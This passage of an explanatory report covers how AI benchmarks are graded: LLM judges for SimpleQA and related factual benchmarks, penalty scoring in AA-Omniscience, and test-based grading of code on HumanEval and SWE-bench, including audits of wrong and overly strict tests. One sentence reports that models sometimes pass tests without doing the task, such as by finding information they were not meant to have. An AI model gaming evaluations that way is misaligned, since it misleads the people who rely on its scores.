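| Accuracy (no penalty) | 0% |
| F-score | Half the F-score |
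| Penalty of 0.5 | 33% |
| Penalty of 1 | 50% |
| Penalty of 9 | 90% |

This threshold is the same for every model, regardless of how it does on the other questions. With a penalty of 1, the extra guesses would lower Claude's score from 2.9 points per 100 questions to −35.8. But someone has to choose the penalty, and the right choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so a doctor and a quiz player would choose differently.

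### How often SimpleQA's labels are wrong

Wei and colleagues read 300 responses, 100 for each label, and disagreed with the judge on two. They don't present this as a formal study. The true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.4%, but even that would be low compared with the rates for the text-matching methods used for trivia.

In another check, Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The judge marked 56 of the answers incorrect, but when they read those 56, they found that 15 were correct, so more than a quarter of the judge's rejections were mistakes. That proportion is high because the annotator was right about 96% of the time, which left few wrong answers to reject. The judge rejected only 1.6% of the annotator's correct answers. If it also rejected 1.6% of the correct answers from a model that is right 40% of the time, only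 about 1% of its rejections would be mistakes.

The other 41 answers did differ from the reference. In 13 cases the annotator had given an incomplete answer or contradicted the source they cited. The remaining 28 pointed to problems with the benchmark, and the estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's items are faulty is based on these. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that didn't specify driving or flying distance. For others, reputable sources disagreed or there was more than one right answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for instance, was on show at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

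The true error rate could be higher than 3%. The estimate assumes that the judge never accepted a wrong answer from the annotator. The check also can't find a wrong reference if all three annotators made the same mistake, which could easily happen if they relied on the same page. Wei and colleagues required sources from two different websites, but Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

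Judges have been less accurate outside SimpleQA. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found that its judge was 92% accurate on short answers. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the memory of AI agents, reports 92.67% on 300 human-labelled answers. SimpleQA's figure is probably higher largely because its annotators had to write questions that were easy to grade.

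### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicate questions and many with conflicting sources, and revised the judge's prompt. To find the prompt's weak points, they had the original judge grade each response ten times at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random, and then read the responses whose grades varied most. This method finds difficult cases without anyone having to label the answers first, but it misses any response that the judge gets wrong every time.

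Four kinds of response often confused the judge:

- correct answers with extra information, or with a correction to the question
- numbers close to the reference, such as 180 stars an hour when the reference is 200
- claims that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find
- vague refusals, such as saying that a character in a television series had worked in a department "for a very long time"

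For numbers, Haas and colleagues dropped the rule about significant figures and wrote an acceptable range into each reference that needed one. Under the old rule, the margin depended on how the reference happened to be rounded. A reference of 120k allowed an error of about 4%, but one of 8,282 allowed almost none. The new ranges depend on the kind of quantity:

| Kind of number | Accepted error | Share of the numerical references reviewed |
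|---|---|---|
| Small counts and exact values | None | 44% |
| Medium-sized quantities, roughly 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 42% |
| Larger quantities | About 5% | 6% |
| Codes, identifiers and data errors | Excluded | 8% |

One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282. The judge used to reject 8,333 but now accepts any number from 8,199 to 8,365.

Rewriting the numerical references raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. That is a large effect for a change in grading alone, given that only 0.4 points separated GPT-5 from o3 on the finished benchmark. The new ranges still depend on judgement, especially when a question asks for an exact figure. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the judge now accepts answers that are off by 100,000.

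The revised rules for hedging allow a response to mention several candidates as long as it settles on one, which the judge then grades. If it doesn't settle on one, the judge labels it "not attempted". The label for "It was either Wout Weghorst or Virgil van Dijk" therefore changes from "incorrect" to "not attempted". Haas and colleagues wanted to make sure that listing guesses is never rewarded, and it gets no credit under the new rule. But the old label was harsher, because an incorrect answer lowers the F-score and an unattempted one doesn't. Other judges still follow the stricter rule. The judge in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) has only two labels and marks such a response incorrect.

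### Refusals and wrong answers

Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) found that the judge for *KoSimpleQA*, a Korean counterpart to SimpleQA, too often labelled responses as not attempted when they should have been marked wrong. Some of these responses falsely claimed that no clear records existed. Others discussed the wrong person without giving the detail the question asked for, or broke down into gibberish.

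Ko and colleagues added examples of these three problems to the prompt, labeled "incorrect". For one model's responses, the judge's agreement with experts on the choice between "incorrect" and "not attempted" rose from 75.27% to 97.58%. Part of that gain comes from spelling out the experts' definition, which the judge had not been given before. The gain may also be smaller for other models, which fail in different ways.

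*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In 84% of cases, its judge and a human annotator agreed on whether a model had declined to answer. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge saw a refusal where the annotator did not. Mistaking a wrong answer for a refusal raises a model's score, since a refusal scores higher than a wrong answer under both the F-score and a fixed penalty. It can also affect calibration error, which Ko and colleagues compute only on attempted questions, because the wrong answer is left out of the calculation.

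### Wrong and incomplete references

A judge that relies on the reference answer will repeat any mistakes in it. While developing FactForm, their grader for trivia answers, Feng and colleagues tested judges on 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but true according to human annotators. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges given only the references scored these answers about 0.3 on average. Judges that were also given retrieved facts scored them between 0.65 and 0.78.

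Reference-based judges err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Across 624 answers, Feng and colleagues found that a judge was too strict in 66 cases and too lenient in only 5. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of the answers to Korean legal questions and wrongly accepted about 0.9%. It often rejected responses that were more specific than a brief official answer. As with text matching, a second check is therefore more useful for rejected answers than for accepted ones.

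The accuracy of 92.67% for *AMA-Bench* doesn't show whether the accepted answers are true, because its annotators also saw the reference answers.

Judges don't always follow the reference either. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade against whatever reference they saw. Half of the answers matched the reference and half did not, so a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. These are the results on SciQ, a set of science questions, with the original reference and then with the replacement:

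| Judge | Plausible replacement | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.1% → 77.1% | 98.5% → 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 91.7% → 72.6% | 98.6% → 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.2% → 95.7% | 99.0% → 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.4% → 98.1% | 97.6% → 95.3% |

The judges did worst on answers that matched the replacement, often rejecting them, apparently because they relied on what they had learned in training. When Lee and colleagues chose a replacement that agreed with what the judge had learned, the drop almost disappeared. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

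The randomly replaced reference answers exaggerate the danger. One named someone who had never played football as the answer to a question about the best goalkeeper, and real reference errors are rarely that absurd. Lee and colleagues emphasise that larger models were not reliably better, but reasoning made a big difference in the table, and GPT-5 lost only one or two points. With a strong judge, this is probably a small problem on ordinary questions. It's more worrying when the facts are newer than the judge's training data, because the judge may reject a correct, up-to-date answer.

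### Judging without a reference

*No Free Labels* (2025) found that, without a correct reference, judges agreed well with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. The usual mistake is to accept wrong answers, as the title of Kranti and Vajjala's *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (2026) suggests. They tested judges in three languages with and without a reference, and varied its position in the prompt. Chandak and colleagues saw the same tendency in free-form answers to multiple-choice questions.

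*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much a reference helps. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50%. On the same 500 pairs, it came out as follows:

| What the judge saw | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither a reference nor background knowledge | 64.5% |
| Background knowledge | 85.2% |
| Reference answer | 91.9% |

The advantage of the reference comes partly from the test's design, because the correct answers repeated the reference and were easy to recognise. The same study found that a reference can do harm when it is only one of many acceptable outputs. When checking summaries, a judge given a reference flagged more of the correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of the two scoring methods. For a question with a single short answer, there is little reason to leave the reference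 out.

### Changing the judge or running it again

Two judges given the same prompt can still disagree. The main judge in *AMA-Bench*, Qwen3-32B, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of 300 answers and with GPT-5.2 on 91.8%. When Feng and colleagues compared DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with GPT-6.1 Terra on trivia answers, the average difference between the models was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 for two judges that gave graded scores.

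Missing verdicts were a bigger problem. With the ordinary judge prompts, GPT-6.1 Terra did not score 8% to 13% of the answers. In earlier tests with DeepSeek, 79% to 89% of the answers that judges marked as impossible to grade were correct. If the same is true of Terra, marking unscored answers as incorrect would lower a model's measured accuracy by several points. Leaving them out would also lower it if they are correct more often than the rest.

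Running the same judge twice changes fewer labels. The average difference between two runs was 0.016 to 0.021 for the three reference-based judges that Feng and colleagues tested. For the judge that answers only correct or incorrect, it was 0.018, so about 18 labels in 1,000 changed. Averaging several runs reduces such changes but can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Text in the response itself can also mislead a judge.

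### Favour towards similar models

There is only weak evidence that LLM judges prefer short factual answers from their own model family, though evaluators often worry about this. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant bias towards their own outputs in judges that had reference answers. The judges could also often grade answers correctly on questions they had themselves answered wrongly, which suggests that they were using the reference. The study doesn't put an upper limit on the effect, so a small bias remains possible.

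Evaluators can guard against a judge favoring its own model family by having a model from another company check the labels. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of tasks that are easy for people, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade answers from several companies' models against references. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the responses marked wrong and flagged 3% of them, or about 0.3% of all responses, as possibly correct. Because the review covered only rejected answers, it would not reveal whether the judge had accepted wrong answers from its own family.

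### Ratings of open-ended answers

Many of the best-known failures of LLM judges come from rating the quality of essays or choosing the better of two chatbot responses, not from grading short factual answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that one fairly accurate judge changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places, and a much smaller judge changed 32%. A judge of short factual answers sees only one response at a time, so it can't make this mistake.

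*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that when LLM judges rated single responses without a reference, their ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale. Ratings of long responses can vary more than judgments of whether two names match, because a long response has no single correct rating.

One result from this research probably does apply to short answers. Yang and colleagues took a majority vote over repeated runs of the same judge, but the runs mostly made the same errors. For the smallest judge, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Combining judges from different model families also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. Judges given the same wrong reference answer would share errors too.

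### How AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its publisher, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2025), argues that models are encouraged to attempt every question when wrong answers carry no penalty. The prompt therefore includes a warning that it is better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer.

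Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge because it matched human grading better than three other models, including GPT-5. They added a fourth label, *partially correct*, for answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail. If the reference for the energy content of a fuel is 24.8, then 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. The main score is the *Omniscience Index*:

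index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The penalty for a wrong answer is fixed at 1, so a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. A partially correct answer earns 0, the same as a refusal, so the border between correct and partially correct matters. The judge's prompt is inconsistent about this border. In one example, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is "100 million". In another, "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28, because it gives more detail than necessary.

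At launch, only 3 of 36 models scored above 0, the score a model would get for refusing every question. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 and got 36% of the questions right. GPT-5 got 39% right but ranked lower because it answered about half of the questions incorrectly. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could use a penalty of 0.5 per wrong answer, which would give a model with 50% accuracy and no refusals a score of 25 instead of 0.

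Scores have since risen a lot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original, so the improvement is larger than the change from 4.8 to 54.

The penalty for wrong answers changes which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its index of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude therefore leads Gemini by 9 points on accuracy but trails it by 8 on the index. If neither model gave any partially correct answers, their F-scores would be almost identical, at about 72.

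## Grading code by running tests

Two correct solutions to the same programming problem may not share a single line, so comparing a program's text with a reference solution is a poor way to grade it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that their model's wrong programs often scored higher than its correct ones on a standard measure of word overlap with the reference. Evaluators instead run the program and check what it does, much as developers do with their own code.

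### From response to label

Chen and colleagues introduced a benchmark called HumanEval. One of its questions asks for a Python function that adds 1 to every number in a list. To label an answer, the grader goes through four steps:

1. Extract the code from the response.
2. Set up an isolated environment with the right versions of Python and any libraries.
3. Run the tests, with limits on time and memory. A test for this question could call the function on [1, 2, 3] and check that it returns [2, 3, 4].
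4. Label the answer correct only if every test passes.

HumanEval was created when models simply continued a text. The prompt gave the first lines of a function, and the evaluators cut off the model's output when it began another function, a class or a comment. Chat models usually explain their code, so a grader now has to find the code block in the response. If the grader also extracts a sentence of the explanation, the program won't run, and a correct function fails every test.

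The isolated environment protects the evaluator's computer from programs written by a model, which could delete files or contact other machines. Chen and colleagues also used a firewall to block network connections that the experiment didn't need.

Programs should have to pass every test, because partial credit would be misleading. For example, a function that always returns an empty list passes any test whose correct result is an empty list. "Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS", which introduced a benchmark of programming-contest problems, also reported the share of tests passed, but only because so few programs passed them all.

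### Single functions and repository repairs

HumanEval has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because they had trained their model on much of GitHub, which has solutions to many existing problems. MBPP, another widely used benchmark, has 974 short Python problems with three tests each. On both benchmarks, the model writes one standalone function per problem.

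SWE-bench is closer to a developer's job. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each starts from an *issue*, a bug report or request that the project's developers have already resolved. The model gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to that code. It doesn't see the tests, most of which the developers wrote for their own use.

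One issue concerns the computer algebra library SymPy. A function for solving equations with remainders left out the solution x = 0 in some cases. Two sets of tests check a patch for an issue like this:

| What the tests check | Before the patch | After a correct patch |
|---|---|---|
| The reported problem | Fail | Pass |
| Behaviour that already worked | Pass | Pass |

The patch gets a 1 only if all the tests in both sets pass. The first set tests whether the function now finds the missing solution, and the second tests whether the patch has broken anything else. Most published scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024.

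### Several attempts at one problem

A developer can run a model several times and keep whichever program works, so code benchmarks often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k programs passes the tests. The simplest way to measure it is to generate k programs per problem and check whether any of them passes. Each problem then gives only a single yes or no, so the score can change a lot from one run to the next.

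Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number of programs, n, count the number that pass, c, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of choices with no passing program, and subtracting that from 1 gives the share with at least one. The benchmark's score is the average of this last share over all problems.

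Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 of them pass:

- For k = 1, pass@k is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30.
- For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs, and 21 of them contain only failures. Pass@k is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

The shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which treats c/n as the chance that any one program passes, underestimates pass@k on average. For k = 5, it gives 0.83 instead of 0.92. In a smaller case, if each program has a 50% chance of passing, the true pass@2 is 0.75. An evaluator who generates two programs will see 0, 1 or 2 pass, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages 0.625. The formula gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages the correct 0.75.

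Evaluators can't use pass@k as the label when they measure a model's confidence, because that confidence is about one particular program. In the example with 10 programs, three of which pass, a confidence of 0.3 in each would be well calibrated, and 0.92 would be far too high. The evaluator needs a separate label for each program, 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

A high pass@k also doesn't mean that a user without tests can find a program that works. Codex-S, which Chen and colleagues trained, wrote at least one passing program in 100 attempts for 77.5% of HumanEval's problems. When they chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token from the 100, a simple measure of confidence, it passed for 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt.

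### Programs that pass but are wrong

A wrong program passes if the tests miss the inputs on which it fails. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval. The task was to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted them but then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. HumanEval's tests used numbers such as 2, 3 and 4, which happened to come out in sorted order. If both lists are [6, 8, 1], the function returns 8, 1, 6.

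To find such errors, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to existing benchmarks. For each HumanEval problem, ChatGPT wrote about 30 new inputs, and a program then produced around 1,000 more by making small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. EvalPlus ran the reference solution on each input to get the expected output. By their count, this raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1.

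These are the results for four models of the time, with one program per problem:

| Model | Original tests | With added tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

The weak tests also affected the ranking. Phind-CodeLlama was behind ChatGPT on the original tests and ahead of it on the larger set. Across all 26 models, the largest relative drop in pass@k was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on k. These models are long out of date, but the larger test set is still in use. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) relies on EvalPlus for both HumanEval and MBPP. On MBPP, EvalPlus raises the average number of tests per problem from 3 to 105.

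Most of the added tests weren't necessary. Liu and colleagues also made a reduced set with about 16 tests per problem, on which GPT-4 scored 78.0%, close to its 76.2% on the full set. The choice of tests mattered more than the number. When they kept only enough tests to run every branch of the reference solution, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%. Tests that had caught wrong programs from other models were much better at catching wrong programs from GPT-4.

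EvalPlus uses reference solutions to produce the expected outputs for its new tests, but 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions were faulty. One was supposed to check whether a date is valid, but it rejected the 31st of every month because its author had left out a pair of brackets. None of the original tests revealed the mistake. New tests based on this solution would have rejected correct programs, so Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them.

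### Wrong patches on SWE-bench

A repair to a large project can go wrong in more places than a single function can, but SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's test files on 877 passing patches from three AI tools. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the developers' own patch passed, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 points.

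Even a project's full set of tests can miss errors. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model write new tests that pass with the developers' patch and fail with the AI's, or the reverse. These tests revealed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and found that 22 were definitely wrong and 4 were correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. The true share is probably higher, because they counted none of the undecided patches as wrong.

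Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. In one SymPy issue, the library wrongly reported imaginary coordinates, but only when a certain setting was off. The AI's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the false report but also made SymPy accept coordinates that really were imaginary.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more aggressively for wrong patches. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-5 strengthen the tests in two stages. GPT-5 first wrote tests for lines of code that were relevant to the fix but that no test had run. It then wrote subtly wrong patches that passed all the existing tests, and added tests to catch them.

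The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. As with HumanEval, running more of the code helped only a little. Writing tests for lines that no test had run raised the number of tasks with a rejected patch from 190 to 198, and designing tests around wrong patches raised it to 251.

How many wrong patches an audit finds depends heavily on how hard it looks. Yu and colleagues also applied UTBoost, an earlier tool that generates tests, to the same patches:

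| Check | Passing patches judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Tests from UTBoost | 1.0% |
| All of the project's own test files (Wang and colleagues) | 7.8% |
| Generated tests and manual review (Wang and colleagues) | About 11% |
| Tests from SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 tasks | 15.2% |
| Tests from SWE-ABS, all tasks | 19.8% |

The researchers found that the new tests for the 53 tasks were too strict, because they required details specific to the developers' patch. The 19.8% comes from corrected versions of those tests.

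Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one Django task, the new tests rejected 25 patches because they didn't convert a database password to text, which matters only if someone sets the password as a number. Yu and colleagues summarise the issue as a request for a different way of passing the password to another program, with no mention of numbers. A careful developer might handle that case, but failing to do so doesn't clearly make a patch wrong. For agents of that period, a share of wrong patches between 10% and 20% seems plausible.

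Models sometimes also pass the tests without doing the task, for instance by finding information they weren't meant to have. NIST, the US standards agency, has documented such cases.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict. Developers write them to check their own fix, so the tests may depend on the names and design they chose. A model that sees only the issue may solve the problem in another way and still fail the tests.

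OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly to remove tasks like this. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining tests rejected correct patches, and models had seen some of the solutions during training.

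To check the tests, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a further team verified any problem that one of them reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the solution that the task doesn't state | 35.5% | 49 |
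| Tests check for features that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, provides an example of an unstated detail. The issue is a request for diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", but that name appears nowhere in the task. A patch that uses a different name fails immediately, even if its diagrams are correct.

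The developers who fixed the SymPy issue about the missing solution x = 0 fixed two other issues at the same time. Their tests cover all three, but the task describes only the first. Models often fixed the problem described and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for a strong model, not to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks are still about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

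Exposure to solutions can help models solve faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Most models working from the description alone would fail a test that requires an unstated name, but a model that has memorized the original fix can pass it.

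OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that were too weak. By then, the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Yu and colleagues had already found that their stronger tests lowered scores on a sample of SWE-bench Pro by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

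### What maintainers would accept

A project's *maintainers* decide which patches become part of its code. They look at more than tests, so their decisions are a useful comparison with test results. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches and said which they would accept. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. METR did not tell them which patches were AI-written.

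The maintainers accepted about 68% of the human patches, although all of these patches had been accepted before. Reviewers evidently differ, and standards may change over time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower on average when graded by maintainers than when graded by tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

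That is much higher than the 10–20% of passing patches that are probably wrong, because maintainers also reject working code. They rejected some patches for bugs or for breaking other parts of the project, and others for style, such as being too long or not following the project's conventions. Patches rejected for style count as false acceptances if the label is supposed to mean "ready to use", but not if it means "solves the issue".

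METR draws only limited conclusions from the gap, because the models had one attempt at each task, whereas human developers normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

METR also checked for false rejections. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and considered the tests mistaken on only one issue. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests more often, but it covered tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. OpenAI's engineers also looked for tests that could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches, which may have had real faults even if they failed an unfair test. METR's sample is also small, so the true share of issues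 with mistaken rejections could plausibly be as high as 19%.

### When the same code gets different labels

Running tests, unlike matching text, can give the same answer different labels on different runs. A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same program, for example because it depends on timing or the order of events. Since every test has to pass, the chance of wrongly failing a correct patch grows with the number of flaky tests. If a task has 50 tests and each fails at random once in 1,000 runs, a correct patch has a 4.9% chance of getting a 0.

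Evaluators can look for flaky tests by running the reference solution repeatedly. Wang and colleagues ran suspicious tests 20 times and discarded those that gave inconsistent results. This works well for tests that fail often. A test that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of passing all 20 runs, but one that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 98% chance.

Time limits can make a correct program fail if it is slow or the computer is busy. Chen and colleagues allowed three seconds per program on APPS. Their model solved 3.7% of interview-level problems when given 1,000 attempts at each, or 7.9% if programs that ran out of time but didn't otherwise fail a test are also counted. Failing these programs may be fair, since programming contests count slow solutions as wrong, but the limit is an unstated requirement if the question doesn't mention speed.

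Software outside the benchmark also changes. A task that downloads a library may get a newer version a year later, and its tests may stop working. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, and found defects in 28 of them, including faulty instructions, weak tests and environments that had changed since release. Repairing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but hardly affected their ranking. These gains came from fixing all the kinds of defects, so outdated software accounts for only part of them.

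Storing a complete copy of the environment, with every library at a fixed version, prevents most of this drift, but the hardware can still vary. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the least and the most computing resources. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, Anthropic ran the same model on the same tasks under six settings, from strict resource limits to none. Under the strictest limits, the infrastructure error rate was 5.8%.

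Some of the 6-point gap may come from better work rather than better grading, because the agent writes and tries out its code in the same environment. The gap is still larger than the one that often separates the top models on a leaderboard. The Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method to set resource limits for version 4.0. They first ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that didn't affect the results.

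Agents' results also vary from one attempt to the next, which is easy to confuse with instability in the grader. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models. Scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the attempt chosen. To separate the two effects, an evaluator can save one set of patches and run the tests on it several times. Any change in the labels must then come from the grader or its environment.

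### Tests or reviewers

Tests show what a program does, while a reviewer who only reads the code has to predict it. Running tests on thousands of answers also costs less than paying people to review them. Reviewers sometimes disagree or fail to reach a decision. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. Wang and colleagues reached no decision on two thirds of the patches they examined, although they had the developers' solutions and tests that showed exactly how each patch differed from them.

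An LLM judge is much cheaper than an engineer, but a patch is harder to judge than a short factual answer. The reference patch is only one of many correct ones, so a difference from it is weak evidence that a patch is wrong. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, they had three language models vote on whether altered patches were equivalent to the developers' patches. They used these votes to find and relax tests that were too strict, but people still found overly strict tests for 53 of the 500 tasks.

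OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro compares AI and human reviewers more directly, though they reviewed tasks rather than individual patches. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers separately reviewed each task. The review using agents identified 200 broken tasks, and the engineers identified 249. The biggest difference was over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. AI reviewers are useful for finding bad tasks, but they seem more likely to overlook weak tests that let wrong code through.

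Reviewers are therefore more useful for checking the tests than for replacing them. Unlike exact match, test execution often accepts incorrect programs as well as rejecting correct ones. Reviewers need to see a sample of passing programs to look for weak tests, and a sample of failing programs to look for tests that are too strict.

A few dozen well-chosen tests can usually establish reliably whether a single, precisely described function is correct. A score of 80% on repository repairs means 80% of the patches passed the available tests. The share that are correct may be noticeably lower, and the share a maintainer would accept without changes is probably lower still.

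## Choosing a grader, checking it and correcting the score

No grader suits every benchmark. The table compares the main kinds and gives one error rate for each, taken from the studies in the preceding sections:

| Grader | What it needs | Usual error | Same label on a second run? | Cost | A measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter extraction | Options and an answer key | Finds no letter or the wrong one | Yes | Almost nothing | Found no answer in 8% of step-by-step responses |
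| Exact match | A list of acceptable answers | Rejects correct answers | Yes | Almost nothing | Rejected 82% of correct trivia answers |
| Symbolic equivalence | Answers that software can parse | Rejects correct answers | Yes, unless it reaches a time limit | Little | Rejected 14% of correct mathematical answers |
| LLM judge with a reference | A reference answer and a capable model | Rejects correct answers | Mostly (about 2% of labels changed) | One model call per answer | Rejected 20% of correct trivia answers and accepted 3% of incorrect ones |
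| Test execution | Good tests and a stable environment | Accepts incorrect programs, sometimes rejects correct ones | Mostly (flaky tests and time limits can change it) | Computing time and a lot of setting up | About 11% of passing patches were wrong |

The rates in the last column come from different sets of answers, so they can't be used to rank the graders. Exact match, for example, would do far better on a benchmark where every answer is a year. The figure for code is also a share of the accepted programs, while most of the others are shares of the correct answers.

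The price of an LLM judge depends mostly on the model. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists 21 judges that cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens in April 2026. At those prices, grading 10,000 answers with a 1,500-token prompt for each would cost about $2 to $75, plus the cost of the output tokens for the verdicts.

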